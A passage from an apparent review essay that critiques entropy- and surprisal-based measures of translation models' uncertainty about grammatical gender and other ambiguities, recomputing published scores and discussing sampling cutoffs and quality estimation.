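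Raising the similarities to a power spreads them out. With a power of 20, a similarity of 0.9 becomes about 0.12, so the expected similarity falls to 0.56 and the S3E rises to 0.58. The table shows all the measures for the three sets of samples, assuming that the sentences with different verbs also have a similarity of 0.9.

| Measure (nats) | 64 masculine, 64 feminine | 110 masculine, 18 feminine | All masculine, two verbs |
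|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over sentences | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy, genders separate | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy, genders merged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S3E | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| S3E, similarity to the power 20 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Gender entropy | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0 |

All of these are versions of the same formula. If S is 1 for identical sentences and 0 for all others, S3E becomes entropy over sentences. If S is 1 for sentences in the same group and 0 otherwise, it becomes semantic entropy or gender entropy, depending on the grouping. Cheng and Vlachos prove that no choice of S gives a higher value than entropy over sentences.

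### What the power does

Cheng and Vlachos introduced the power because random samples from a good translation model often have similarities above 0.8, which makes them hard to tell apart. They write the power as e^α and choose α by trial. An α of 3 gives a power of about 20, and an α of 6 gives about 403. At a power of 403, even a similarity of 0.99 shrinks to 0.02, so only nearly identical sentences still count as similar. S3E is then close to entropy over sentences and has the same weakness. A higher power makes gender differences more visible, but also harmless rewording.

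Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose the α that gave the highest correlation between S3E and the entropy of the gender labels. This makes S3E more sensitive to gender, but any agreement between S3E and gender entropy is then partly a result of the tuning. A single power also cannot correct an embedding model that puts the wrong sentences close together. Suppose the masculine and feminine versions have a similarity of 0.97, while the versions with different verbs have 0.9. At a power of 20, the even gender split scores 0.26 and the all-masculine set scores 0.58, so the model with no uncertainty about gender appears more uncertain.

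The published scores show that S3E responds to more than gender. A split between two genders can produce at most 0.69 nats, but the averages in the study range from 0.89 to 6.99. In the mechanic example, one model's Spanish translations of the "they" sentence scored 0.74 even though the noun was masculine in every sample.

Sometimes the extra sensitivity is useful. Russian past-tense verbs also show gender, and one model translated "The courier thanked" with a masculine noun and a verb that was sometimes masculine and sometimes feminine. Gender entropy was zero because it is calculated only from the noun, while S3E was 0.65. Gender entropy also depends on correct labels, and the program sometimes labelled masculine Russian nouns as neutral. Researchers would need a new labelling program for other ambiguities, such as formal and informal "you", whereas S3E and semantic entropy need no new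 labels.

### How Cheng and Vlachos tested S3E

Cheng and Vlachos developed S3E to predict which translations were poor. They tested it on three language pairs with different amounts of training data. For each source, they drew 128 samples to measure the model's uncertainty and produced one translation with beam search. They then checked how strongly the uncertainty correlated with the quality of that translation, as scored by CometKiwi, a program for quality estimation (scoring a translation without a human reference). The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean that uncertainty predicted the order of quality perfectly.

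| Measure of uncertainty | English–German | Estonian–English | Nepali–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over sentences | 0.371 | 0.369 | 0.567 |
| Average surprisal per token | 0.315 | 0.539 | 0.530 |
| S3E, comparing spelling, tuned power | 0.390 | 0.523 | 0.591 |
| S3E, comparing embeddings, power 1 | 0.304 | 0.543 | 0.562 |
| S3E, comparing embeddings, tuned power | 0.487 | 0.655 | 0.676 |

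The version with embeddings did best for all three language pairs when its power was tuned. Without tuning, it did worse than entropy over sentences for English–German, so the choice of power matters a lot.

A second experiment used human ratings of translations from other models. It measured the surprisal of each rated translation, meaning how little the translation resembled the model's own samples. Surprisal beat the usual probability-based measures by a wide margin for Estonian and Nepali, but only slightly for German (0.436 against 0.421). CometKiwi, which was trained on human ratings, did better still for all three language pairs.

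The most relevant result for gender came from a test on names. Cheng and Vlachos measured how many of the names in the human translation, such as those of people and places, also appeared in the model's translation. When S3E used embeddings to measure similarity, its correlation with this measure was 0.239 for Estonian and 0.256 for Nepali. The correlations rose to 0.500 and 0.467 when they defined similarity as the share of names two samples had in common. They conclude that the definition of similarity should match the question, which supports comparing genders when the question is about gender.

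These experiments show that S3E can identify sources a model translates badly, but not that it can identify ambiguous sources, because an ambiguous source may have several good translations that differ in meaning.

### Preferring the correct gender

Staliūnaitė and colleagues built two scores from these measures, one for each of their conditions for an unbiased model. The score for clear sentences, relative surprisal, compares a translation that has the correct gender with one that has the wrong gender:

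ΔI = [I(correct) − I(incorrect)] / ½[I(correct) + I(incorrect)]

A negative score means the correct translation is less surprising. The score can range from −2 to 2. Suppose 110 of 128 samples for the "she" sentence are feminine. If surprisal depends only on gender, it is −ln 0.859 = 0.15 for the feminine and −ln 0.141 = 1.96 for the masculine, so ΔI is −1.71.

With S3E, the scores are usually much closer to zero. Professional translators wrote the masculine and feminine translations, and their wording may differ from anything the model writes. If the correct version has an average similarity of 0.80 to the model's samples and the incorrect version 0.78, the surprisals are 0.223 and 0.248, and ΔI is only −0.11. Most of each surprisal comes from wording that the two versions share.

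To validate ΔI, Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared it with gender accuracy, the share of clear sentences in which a model's translation has the right gender. Across 16 pairs of model and target language, the rank correlation was −0.84 when ΔI was computed with S3E, so more accurate models tended to have lower ΔI scores, as expected. The correlation was −0.42 when ΔI was computed with semantic entropy, and it was not statistically significant. Part of the strong correlation for S3E reflects differences between languages, since the models were generally more accurate in Spanish than in Russian.

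Gender entropy had a correlation of 0.29, which was also not significant and in the wrong direction. This is odd because gender entropy measures gender most directly. Staliūnaitė and colleagues attribute S3E's advantage to gender marking on verbs and adjectives. Another possible reason is that gender-based surprisal is infinite (−ln 0) when no sample has the correct gender. The paper gives no rule for such cases, which could be common for a model that strongly prefers one gender.

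None of the measures correlated significantly with gender accuracy on a second set of sentences, from mGeNTE. The "incorrect" translations there avoid gender instead of getting it wrong, so a model is less likely to give them a low probability. The strong correlation for S3E therefore supports using it to compare models on unambiguous sentences, where one gender is right and the other is wrong. Using it on ambiguous sentences needs separate evidence, because gender accuracy can't be measured when both genders are correct.

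### An ordering without a target

The score for ambiguous sentences, relative entropy, compares a model's entropy H on clear and ambiguous versions of the same sentences:

ΔH = [H(clear) − H(ambiguous)] / ½[H(clear) + H(ambiguous)]

The score is negative when the model is more uncertain about the ambiguous versions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues say an unbiased model should minimise it, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a better spread of probability. The table shows gender entropy for four invented models.

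| Split on clear sentences | Split on ambiguous sentences | H(clear) | H(ambiguous) | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | 90/10 | 0.056 | 0.325 | −1.41 |
| 99/1 | 50/50 | 0.056 | 0.693 | −1.70 |
| 99.99/0.01 | 99/1 | 0.001 | 0.056 | −1.93 |
| 80/20 | 50/50 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.32 |

The model with a 90/10 split on ambiguous sentences scores −1.41, although Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe an equal split as ideal. The model with the best (lowest) score gives one gender 99% of the probability when the source leaves the gender open. It scores well because it is even more certain about clear sentences, and ΔH depends only on the ratio of the two entropies. The model in the last row splits ambiguous sentences exactly 50/50 but has the weakest score because it is also uncertain about clear ones.

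ΔH therefore tests whether uncertainty is higher for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, but not whether it is high enough or whether the probabilities match a chosen target. Since entropy ignores which gender is more likely, ΔH also misses a preference for the wrong gender on clear sentences, which ΔI would reveal. For ambiguous sentences, the simplest remedy is to report the split itself, such as 110 masculine and 18 feminine, which can be compared with any target, unlike its entropy of 0.41 nats.

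Some of the published ΔH scores also don't follow the formula. The WinoMT scores for OPUS-MT and M2M100, two older translation models, match the difference in entropy divided by the entropy on clear sentences alone. M2M100's gender entropies in Spanish were 0.25 and 0.09, for which the formula gives about 0.94, but the paper reports 0.64. TowerPlus's scores are plain differences. Its S3E values in French were 2.72 and 3.46, for which the formula gives −0.24, but the paper reports −0.74. All three calculations give the same sign, so readers can still tell which entropy was higher, but they need to recalculate the scores from the entropies to compare their sizes.

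### Readings that sampling leaves out

All these measures assume that the samples represent the model's distribution, but even ordinary sampling can miss a rare form. If the feminine form has a probability of 0.01, there is a 28% chance that none of 128 samples will contain it (0.99¹²⁸). Removing unlikely tokens before sampling, as top-p sampling does, can exclude a reading altogether.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues used epsilon sampling, which keeps only tokens whose probability is above a cutoff ε and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. One reason to drop the other tokens is that models have difficulty estimating very small probabilities, as Columbia University's *Generation Algorithms* points out. The cutoff is normally tiny. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), which Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite for the method, suggests thinking of ε as about 0.0009.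 It also proposes a variant that lowers the cutoff further when many tokens are plausible. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, mentions suggested values from 0.0003 to 0.0009. Cheng and Vlachos used a much higher cutoff of 0.02.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues report a cutoff of 0.2. At that level, at most four tokens can remain at any step, and a feminine article with a probability of 0.15 never appears. The next table shows the gender entropy a researcher would measure with unlimited samples if "El" and "La" were the only options.

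| Model's probability for "La" | True entropy | Cutoff 0.0009 | Cutoff 0.02 | Cutoff 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The cutoff applies to each token, not each reading, so a fairly likely reading can disappear. If a model gives "El" a probability of 0.7, "La" 0.15 and "Una" 0.15, the feminine has a total probability of 0.3, but every sample will be masculine if the cutoff is above 0.15. If no token exceeds the cutoff, the program needs a fallback, such as taking the most probable token, which is greedy decoding for that step.

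Truncation can even reverse the sign of ΔH. Suppose a model gives the masculine a probability of 0.99 with "he", 0.45 with "she" and 0.85 with "they". Its entropy averages 0.37 on the two clear sentences and is 0.42 on the ambiguous one, so ΔH is −0.13, which meets the condition for an unbiased model. With a cutoff of 0.2, the feminine disappears from the "he" and "they" samples but remains in the "she" samples. The measured entropies become 0.34 and 0, so ΔH becomes 2, the worst possible score. OPUS-MT's Spanish samples for the mechanic fit this pattern, with both genders for "she" and only the masculine for "they". The samples don't show how much probability the model gave the feminine in the "they" sentence, which could have been almost 0.2.

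The cutoff of 0.2 may be a misprint for 0.02, the value in Cheng and Vlachos's earlier study. It appears only once, in the description of the method, and the preprint by Staliūnaitė and colleagues names the sampling method without giving a cutoff. However, one result fits 0.2 better. For the French versions of the mechanic sentence with "he" and "they", OPUS-MT's S3E was 0.00, so its 128 samples must have been almost identical. That is much more likely with a cutoff of 0.2 than with 0.02, although a very confident model could produce it with either. Staliūnaitė and colleagues have released their code, so anyone can check the setting and rerun the experiment with a lower one.

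When the translation begins with an article, researchers can read the probabilities of "El" and "La" directly from the model instead of sampling. This is harder in Russian, which has no articles, or when the translation begins with another word. Sampling without a cutoff also works in those cases, but it produces some odd translations that the grammar program may be unable to label.

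## Tests on matched clear and ambiguous sentences

A model that handles ambiguity well should give more varied translations of a sentence with "they" than of the same sentence with "he" or "she". Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this on 1,584 sentences from WinoMT, in sets that differ only in the pronoun, so length, topic and occupation can't explain a difference in entropy. The target languages were Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian.

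A second test used mGeNTE, which has 1,500 sentences, with translations into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek. The context settles the gender in half of the sentences and leaves it open in the other half. The two halves contain different sentences, so a difference in entropy between them could also come from differences in length or difficulty.

The study drew 128 translations of each source sentence from each of four models. OPUS-MT is a family of translation models trained on freely available translated texts, and M2M100 is a single model that translates between any two of 100 languages. Tower+ 9B is an openly available large language model that translates well. The fourth model was a "debiased" version of OPUS-MT. The researchers altered its internal representations of occupation words so that they no longer pointed towards one gender. They did this only for occupations that form a single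 token, and only in the part of the model that processes the source.

### Clear sentences

WinoMT contains sentences that fit a stereotype, such as those where a mechanic is "he", and sentences that go against one. The older models were much better at the stereotypical sentences. The table shows how often each model gave the person the right gender, first for stereotypical sentences and then for the others.

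| Target language | OPUS-MT | Debiased OPUS-MT | M2M100 | Tower+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 68% / 52% | 68% / 53% | 71% / 51% | 87% / 88% |
| French | 64% / 47% | 65% / 48% | 62% / 48% | 76% / 75% |
| Ukrainian | 45% / 34% | 46% / 34% | 48% / 37% | 58% / 59% |
| Russian | 49% / 33% | 48% / 33% | 48% / 37% | 51% / 53% |

Tower+ was about equally accurate on both kinds of sentence, so it evidently used the pronoun more than the stereotype. The Russian figures understate every model's accuracy, because the grammar program labelled some masculine nouns as neutral.

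These accuracies are the standard for judging relative surprisal (ΔI), which measures whether a model prefers a correct translation to an incorrect one. ΔI is based on 100 professionally translated sentences in each language. The translators' judgements of which gender was correct agreed closely with the WinoMT labels, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The published correlation between accuracy and ΔI, computed with similarity-sensitive entropy (S3E), is −0.84. Two errors seem to affect this figure. For every model and language, the study reports the same accuracy for all clear sentences as for stereotypical sentences alone. The ΔI scores of the three older models also appear to be listed beside the wrong models, judging by the surprisals in the study's appendix.

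Neither slip undermines the result. Recomputing ΔI from the surprisals gives a correlation of −0.87 with accuracy on stereotypical sentences and −0.91 with accuracy on the others. The second figure is more convincing because a model cannot get those sentences right by following the stereotype. The difference in log probability between the correct and incorrect translations did not correlate with accuracy (0.00), so the validation supports S3E specifically. On mGeNTE, the correlation for S3E was −0.40 and not statistically significant.

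### Entropy by language

The results for ambiguous sentences were less consistent. Each cell in the next table gives the average S3E for clear sentences, then for ambiguous ones, with the relative entropy (ΔH) in brackets. These ΔH values follow the study's formula, unlike most of the published WinoMT scores. A negative ΔH means the model was more uncertain about the ambiguous sentences, as it should be.

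| Target language | OPUS-MT | Debiased OPUS-MT | M2M100 | Tower+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23, 1.12 (0.09) | 0.97, 0.89 (0.09) | 1.79, 1.45 (0.21) | 1.67, 1.82 (−0.09) |
| French | 1.79, 1.43 (0.22) | 1.21, 1.08 (0.11) | 3.22, 2.78 (0.15) | 2.72, 3.46 (−0.24) |
| Ukrainian | 1.96, 2.16 (−0.10) | 1.98, 2.15 (−0.08) | 2.05, 2.28 (−0.11) | 4.12, 4.85 (−0.16) |
| Russian | 1.56, 1.68 (−0.07) | 1.05, 0.97 (0.08) | 1.83, 2.29 (−0.22) | 3.15, 3.63 (−0.14) |

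In Spanish and French, all three older models were less uncertain when the gender was ambiguous than when the pronoun revealed it. Only Tower+ was more uncertain in the ambiguous case, as it should be, in all four languages.

Applying the formula to every model makes Tower+'s lead much smaller. Tower+'s published scores are plain differences in entropy, so they look large beside the other models' scores. Three of them, −0.74 in French, −0.73 in Ukrainian and −0.48 in Russian, are the best published scores among the 16 combinations of model and language. In the recomputed ranking, M2M100 in Russian moves from fourth place to second, and Tower+ in Spanish falls from fifth to seventh. M2M100 becomes the best model in Russian, and Tower+ leads in three languages instead of four. The tables give no margins of error, so it is hard to say whether the smaller differences are meaningful.

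### Is the extra uncertainty about gender?

The older models look worse on gender entropy, which depends only on the gender of the noun. The table shows average gender entropy for clear sentences, then for ambiguous ones.

| Target language | OPUS-MT | Debiased OPUS-MT | M2M100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.21, 0.13 | 0.24, 0.16 | 0.25, 0.09 |
| French | 0.23, 0.08 | 0.23, 0.09 | 0.25, 0.17 |
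| Ukrainian | 0.20, 0.14 | 0.22, 0.15 | 0.18, 0.16 |
| Russian | 0.12, 0.03 | 0.12, 0.06 | 0.15, 0.10 |

In all 12 cases, the models were less uncertain about gender when the source left it open than when the source made it clear. Semantic entropy was also lower for the ambiguous sentences in 11 of the 12. Gender entropy for ambiguous sentences was at most 0.17 nats, equivalent to splitting every sentence about 96 to 4 between the two genders. An even split would score 0.69. The study reports a high sampling cutoff, which may have removed some of the rarer forms, so the models' true gender entropy could be higher.

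The good S3E results in Ukrainian and Russian therefore do not come from the noun's gender. Some of the extra variation may be in verbs, which also show gender in those languages, and some may have nothing to do with gender.

The study gives no gender entropy for Tower+, where it would matter most, but Tower+'s S3E rose too much for gender to be the whole explanation. Suppose a model goes from always using one gender to using each half the time, and its wording otherwise varies as much as before. Each translation is still as similar as before to the half of the samples that share its gender, so its expected similarity to all the samples falls by at most half. S3E then rises by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Tower+'s average S3E rose by 0.74 nats in French and 0.73 in Ukrainian.

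Some of the rest probably comes from the pronoun. "They had completed the repair" can mean that the mechanic did it alone or that several people did it, and Spanish uses "había completado" for the first and "habían completado" for the second. Changing "she" to "they" therefore makes the number of people uncertain as well as the gender. A model could become more uncertain about the number and still write "el mecánico" every time.

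### The mechanic in three languages

The results for the mechanic sentence show how ΔH can improve or worsen for the wrong reasons. The table gives S3E for each pronoun and, for "she", the number of translations out of 128 that used a feminine noun. The last column applies the study's formula to this one set of sentences.

| Model and target language | "he" | "she" | Feminine nouns for "she" | "they" | ΔH |
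|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT, Spanish | 0.75 | 1.64 | 43 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Debiased OPUS-MT, Spanish | 0.82 | 1.85 | 55 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| OPUS-MT, Ukrainian | 2.41 | 2.75 | 72 | 2.38 | 0.08 |
| Debiased OPUS-MT, Ukrainian | 1.57 | 2.05 | 128 | 2.03 | −0.11 |
| OPUS-MT, Russian | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.37 | −0.77 |

In Spanish, OPUS-MT used only masculine nouns for "he" and "they", and the entropies for those two sentences are almost equal. The poor ΔH comes from the "she" sentence, where the model wrongly used the masculine in 85 of 128 translations. This mix of masculine and feminine raises the average entropy for the clear sentences. If the model had written "la mecánica" every time, and the entropy for "she" had fallen to 0.75 as a result, ΔH would have dropped from 0.47 to 0.01, even though the model would have treated the ambiguous sentence the same way.

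The same thing happens beyond this example. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that masculine cues in a sentence generally lowered S3E and feminine cues tended to raise it, which they attribute to a masculine default. When that default conflicts with the pronoun "she", the model gives varied translations of a clear sentence. ΔH thus mixes two faults, too much uncertainty about clear sentences and too little about ambiguous ones. Reporting the entropy for "he", "she" and "they" separately would distinguish the two.

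The Ukrainian results show a different problem. The model translated "they" using only masculine nouns before debiasing and only feminine nouns after it, so it was no more uncertain about the mechanic's gender than before. Staliūnaitė and colleagues say their score detects this failure, because the entropy for "they" fell from 2.38 to 2.03, and they report a positive ΔH. But the entropy for the clear sentences fell further, from an average of 2.58 to 1.81. By their formula, ΔH moved from 0.08 to −0.11, which counts as an improvement.

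When translating into Russian, OPUS-MT never used a feminine noun for the mechanic, even when the pronoun was "she", yet its ΔH of −0.77 is by far the best in the table. Its entropies were all low, so a small difference in wording between the sentences was enough to produce a large ratio.

### What debiasing changed

Debiasing had small, mixed effects across all of WinoMT. Gender accuracy on clear sentences that fit the stereotype changed by less than one percentage point in every language. ΔH halved in French, from 0.22 to 0.11, and barely changed in Spanish. It became slightly worse in Ukrainian, and in Russian it went from −0.07 to 0.08, which has the wrong sign.

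In French, the debiased model's translations of ambiguous sentences were more alike than the original's, with an S3E of 1.08 against 1.43. The French score still improved because the translations of clear sentences converged even more. Gender entropy on ambiguous sentences rose in all four languages, but only by 0.01 to 0.03 nats.

The method changed the outputs most in Ukrainian, where masculine nouns fell by 8.41%, compared with 0.88% to 2.49% in the other languages. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that limited Ukrainian training data may have left the model less stable and therefore easier to change. On mGeNTE, debiasing made almost no difference except in Italian, where ΔH rose from 0.04 to 0.19. They say the effect may be small because the sentences in mGeNTE are not explicitly stereotypical.

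These results are not surprising, because removing the association between "mechanic" and men does not remove a model's general tendency to use masculine forms, which can affect any occupation. It also does not push the model toward an even split. Other debiasing methods might do better, particularly ones that train the model on both translations of an ambiguous sentence.

### Does a more accurate model handle ambiguity better?

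Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that high translation accuracy does not go together with appropriate uncertainty. They had already drawn this conclusion in their preprint, which covered only OPUS-MT, its debiased version and M2M100. In the published study they added Tower+, and they write that its scores suggest better models are less biased. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless one separates comparisons between languages from comparisons between models.

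Across the 16 combinations of model and language on WinoMT, there is little sign that more accurate models handle ambiguity better. The rank correlation between gender accuracy on stereotypical sentences and the recomputed ΔH is 0.26, which is weak and in the wrong direction. This is mostly because the older models were more accurate in Spanish and French, where their ΔH was positive, than in Ukrainian and Russian, where it was usually negative. Those negative scores are doubtful evidence that less accurate models handle ambiguity better, because the older models' gender entropy had the wrong sign in all four languages.

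Within a language, the most accurate model usually did best. Tower+ had the highest gender accuracy in all four languages and the lowest ΔH in three. On mGeNTE it had the lowest ΔH in every language:

| Target language | OPUS-MT | Debiased OPUS-MT | M2M100 | Tower+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.06 | −0.08 |
| German | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.06 | −0.26 |
| Italian | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
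| Greek | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The study reports the same two entropies, 3.77 and 4.08, for Tower+ in both Spanish and Italian, which may be a copying error. In Greek, Tower+ was the worst translator of the four models. It scored 66 on COMET, which rates translations against a human reference, while the others scored about 78, and its gender accuracy was also the lowest by a small margin. It still had the only negative ΔH, so something other than accuracy may explain its results.

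Tower+ is the only large language model in the study, and it differs from the others in size, design and training data, so we can't tell from its results which difference matters. Part of its advantage on WinoMT probably comes from making fewer errors on "she" sentences, which lowers the entropy of the clear cases. That is a real improvement in translating clear sentences, but not in handling ambiguity. Manna and colleagues' results for TowerPlus show that a model can follow pronouns well and still default strongly to the masculine for "they".

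Within a single model, accuracy and uncertainty were more closely related. Staliūnaitė and colleagues divided the translations into three groups by COMET score. For models with a negative ΔH, the difference in uncertainty between clear and ambiguous sentences was usually largest in the group with the best translations. This may be because a model varies its translations of a difficult sentence whether or not the gender is clear, so ambiguity has less effect.

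In question answering, Tang and colleagues found that larger, more capable models tended to produce more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question, which gives some support to the idea that better models detect more ambiguity. This may not carry over to gender. Finding a second answer to a factual question takes knowledge, but any model trained on text containing "la mecánica" can produce the second translation of "the mechanic".

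The evidence so far therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in the study's abstract. Greater accuracy on clear sentences does not guarantee appropriate uncertainty about ambiguous ones. However, one modern model did better than the older ones on both, at least as measured by S3E.

### Other ambiguities, from Chinese into English

*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* covers ambiguities unrelated to gender. Its new dataset, CHA-Gen, contains 2,414 ambiguous and 3,298 clear phrases and sentences built on 18 grammatical patterns. One phrase can mean "milk bread" or "milk and bread", and another can mean "translate documents" or "translated documents". Language models generated most of the examples from these patterns, and people checked those a model had marked as ambiguous. The study also used CHAmbi, an existing collection with 893 ambiguous sentences,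 mostly from the internet.

The researchers paired each ambiguous sentence with a clear one. CHAmbi includes clear versions. For CHA-Gen, they chose the clear sentence that looked most similar, so the match is looser than in WinoMT, where only the pronoun changes. They then sampled 50 English translations of each sentence from 11 Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and measured semantic entropy.

Ordinary entailment models often missed small differences that change the meaning, such as the one between "fully enclosed space" and "all enclosed space", so the researchers had GPT-4.1 judge 200,000 pairs of translations and trained a smaller model on its judgements. This probably makes their semantic entropy more reliable than that of Staliūnaitė and colleagues, who used an ordinary entailment model.

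Every model had a higher average entropy for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, on both datasets. The study also plots, without giving the values, the share of pairs in which the ambiguous sentence had the higher entropy. This share was generally higher for base models than for instruction-tuned ones. It was lowest for sentences with missing information, which tend to be vague without having several distinct meanings. It was second lowest for sentences in which a pronoun could refer to more than one person. English can often keep such a pronoun ambiguous, so the translator does not need to choose.

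The same is true of some phrases in CHA-Gen. One can mean a small shop for pets or a shop for small pets, and "small pet store" covers both. A model that always translates it as "small pet store" has zero entropy without making an error. Tests of this kind therefore need to separate ambiguities that force a choice in the target language from those that do not.

### A smaller gap after instruction tuning

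The study concludes that instruction tuning makes models overconfident, because it narrows the entropy gap between ambiguous and clear sentences. The table shows CHA-Gen averages in nats, with ΔH added for comparison with the gender results.

| Model | Base: clear, ambiguous | Gap | ΔH | Tuned: clear, ambiguous | Gap | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.31, 1.61 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.38, 0.44 | 0.06 | −0.15 |
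| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.30, 1.55 | 0.25 | −0.17 | 0.29, 0.36 | 0.07 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.99, 1.23 | 0.24 | −0.21 | 0.25, 0.31 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.07, 1.32 | 0.25 | −0.21 | 0.31, 0.41 | 0.10 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.98, 1.20 | 0.21 | −0.20 | 0.24, 0.31 | 0.07 | −0.25 |

The gap did shrink in every model, but tuning also cut the entropy of clear sentences by about three quarters. Relative to the average entropy, the gap grew in four of these five models, and in all five on CHAmbi. Instruction tuning usually improved the models on the score that Staliūnaitė and colleagues used for gender.

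The relative gap measures how strongly a model distinguishes ambiguous sentences from clear ones, given how much its translations usually vary. The level of entropy matters more if a system is supposed to find both meanings by sampling, because at 0.44 nats or less, most samples from a tuned model express the same meaning, even when the source is ambiguous.

Not all of the base models' extra entropy is useful, though. Their translations of clear sentences had an entropy of about 1 nat or more, higher than the tuned models reached on ambiguous ones. Much of that entropy must come from mistakes. On average, the base models' translations scored lower for quality than the tuned models', although the best of the base models' 50 translations scored higher.

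Individual examples are better evidence of overconfidence than the averages are. For example, the phrase "保护主人的猫" can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The table shows how often four models chose each meaning.

| Model | Base: "the cat that protects" | Base: "protect the cat" | Tuned: "the cat that protects" | Tuned: "protect the cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 42% | 100% | 0% |
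| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 46% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |

Each of the four tuned models gave the same meaning every time, but two chose one meaning and two chose the other, so they can't all be following strong evidence about what the phrase usually means. Tuning also did more than exaggerate existing preferences, since the 7B and 8B models settled on the meaning that their base versions had chosen slightly less often.

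Confidence is easier to defend in another of the study's examples. A sentence that usually means that someone protects the weak can, in principle, also mean that the weak do the protecting. The base models chose the usual meaning at least 92% of the time and never chose the other. The study describes this as a bias towards dominant interpretations, but if writers almost always intend the usual meaning, a model that matches their intentions should be nearly certain of it. To tell whether the models are biased or rightly confident, researchers would need to know how often people intend each meaning, and the dataset only labels sentences as ambiguous or clear.

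Asking the models directly about ambiguity worked poorly. Instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were shown an ambiguous and a clear sentence from CHA-Gen and asked which was more ambiguous. They were right 51% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results improved in most cases when the models were asked to reason step by step before answering. In some of its failures, Qwen3-32B described both meanings correctly but then called the sentence unambiguous because one meaning seemed more natural.

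### Earlier tests and larger models

The direct approach has a longer history in English. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 examples annotated by linguists. It identifies ambiguity through conclusions that follow from one meaning of a sentence but not another. When GPT-4 wrote out the different meanings, human judges considered its answers correct 32% of the time, compared with 90% for those in the dataset. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

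*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) used AmbiEnt to test a method that divides a model's uncertainty among the parts of its input. The total uncertainty the method measured for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini models separated ambiguous inputs from clear ones. This suggests that newer models' answers do carry information about ambiguity, at least when a method is designed to detect it.

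General measures of uncertainty are much weaker detectors of ambiguity. In their study of error prediction in question answering, Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured how often an ambiguous question had higher semantic entropy than a clear one. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened between 50% and 56% of the time on three datasets, where 50% is chance. On one of the datasets, a classifier trained on the model's internal states reached 71% to 73%. So an average difference like the one in the Chinese study can be real but of little use for deciding whether a particular sentence is ambiguous.

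Researchers have tested the strongest commercial models less thoroughly on translation. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but used only one translation per sentence, so it could not measure their uncertainty.

Newer models can still get the gender wrong when the source makes it clear. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google Translate all translated "nurses" as "sestry", the Czech word for female nurses. The example shows that a stereotype can still outweigh the evidence in a sentence, and can push a translation towards the feminine as well as the masculine. The benchmark collects sentences that leading models fail on, so it does not measure how common such errors are.

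Nobody seems to have repeated the matched test with "he", "she" and "they" on models of this class. Anyone who can request 128 translations of a sentence could run it by counting how many are masculine, without access to the models' internals.

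## Why uncertainty is read as poor quality, and when that misleads

Developers usually measure a translation model's uncertainty to judge whether a translation is good, and seldom to detect ambiguity. The least computationally demanding way to estimate quality without a human reference translation is to reuse the probabilities the model computed while translating. Developers then treat low probability or high entropy as a sign of a poor translation. By that standard, a model that stays uncertain about the mechanic's gender looks worse than one that always writes "el mecánico".

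### Probability as a quality score

Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, assumed that the more confident a model is, the better its translation. Their simplest score is the average log probability of the T tokens in the translation:

TP = (1/T) ∑ ln p(y_t | y_<t, x)

Another of their scores averages the entropy of the model's probabilities at each step. They also translated each sentence many times using dropout, which switches off different random parts of the network each time, and took large differences between the results as a sign of a poor translation. They compared these scores with human ratings of translated Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs. The best scores rivalled the leading quality estimation programs of the time, which were trained on human ratings.

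They left aleatoric uncertainty to future work, although they noted that differences between translations might partly reflect ambiguity in the source. This ambiguity lowers a translation's score. In the invented example, the three tokens of "La mecánica llamó" have probabilities of 0.45, 1 and 0.9, which give a TP score of −0.30. If the source had included "she" and the model had given "La" a probability of 0.99, the same three words would have scored −0.04, although the translation is correct in both cases.

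In a sentence of 20 tokens, the uncertain article lowers the average log-probability per token by only 0.04 nats, so TP mostly reflects other things, such as paraphrase variation, which can lower the probability of many more tokens than gender does. The penalty for gender is larger when a developer multiplies the probabilities instead of averaging their logarithms, because a single factor of 0.45 then cuts the score by more than half, however long the sentence is.

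### Why it works when one answer is right

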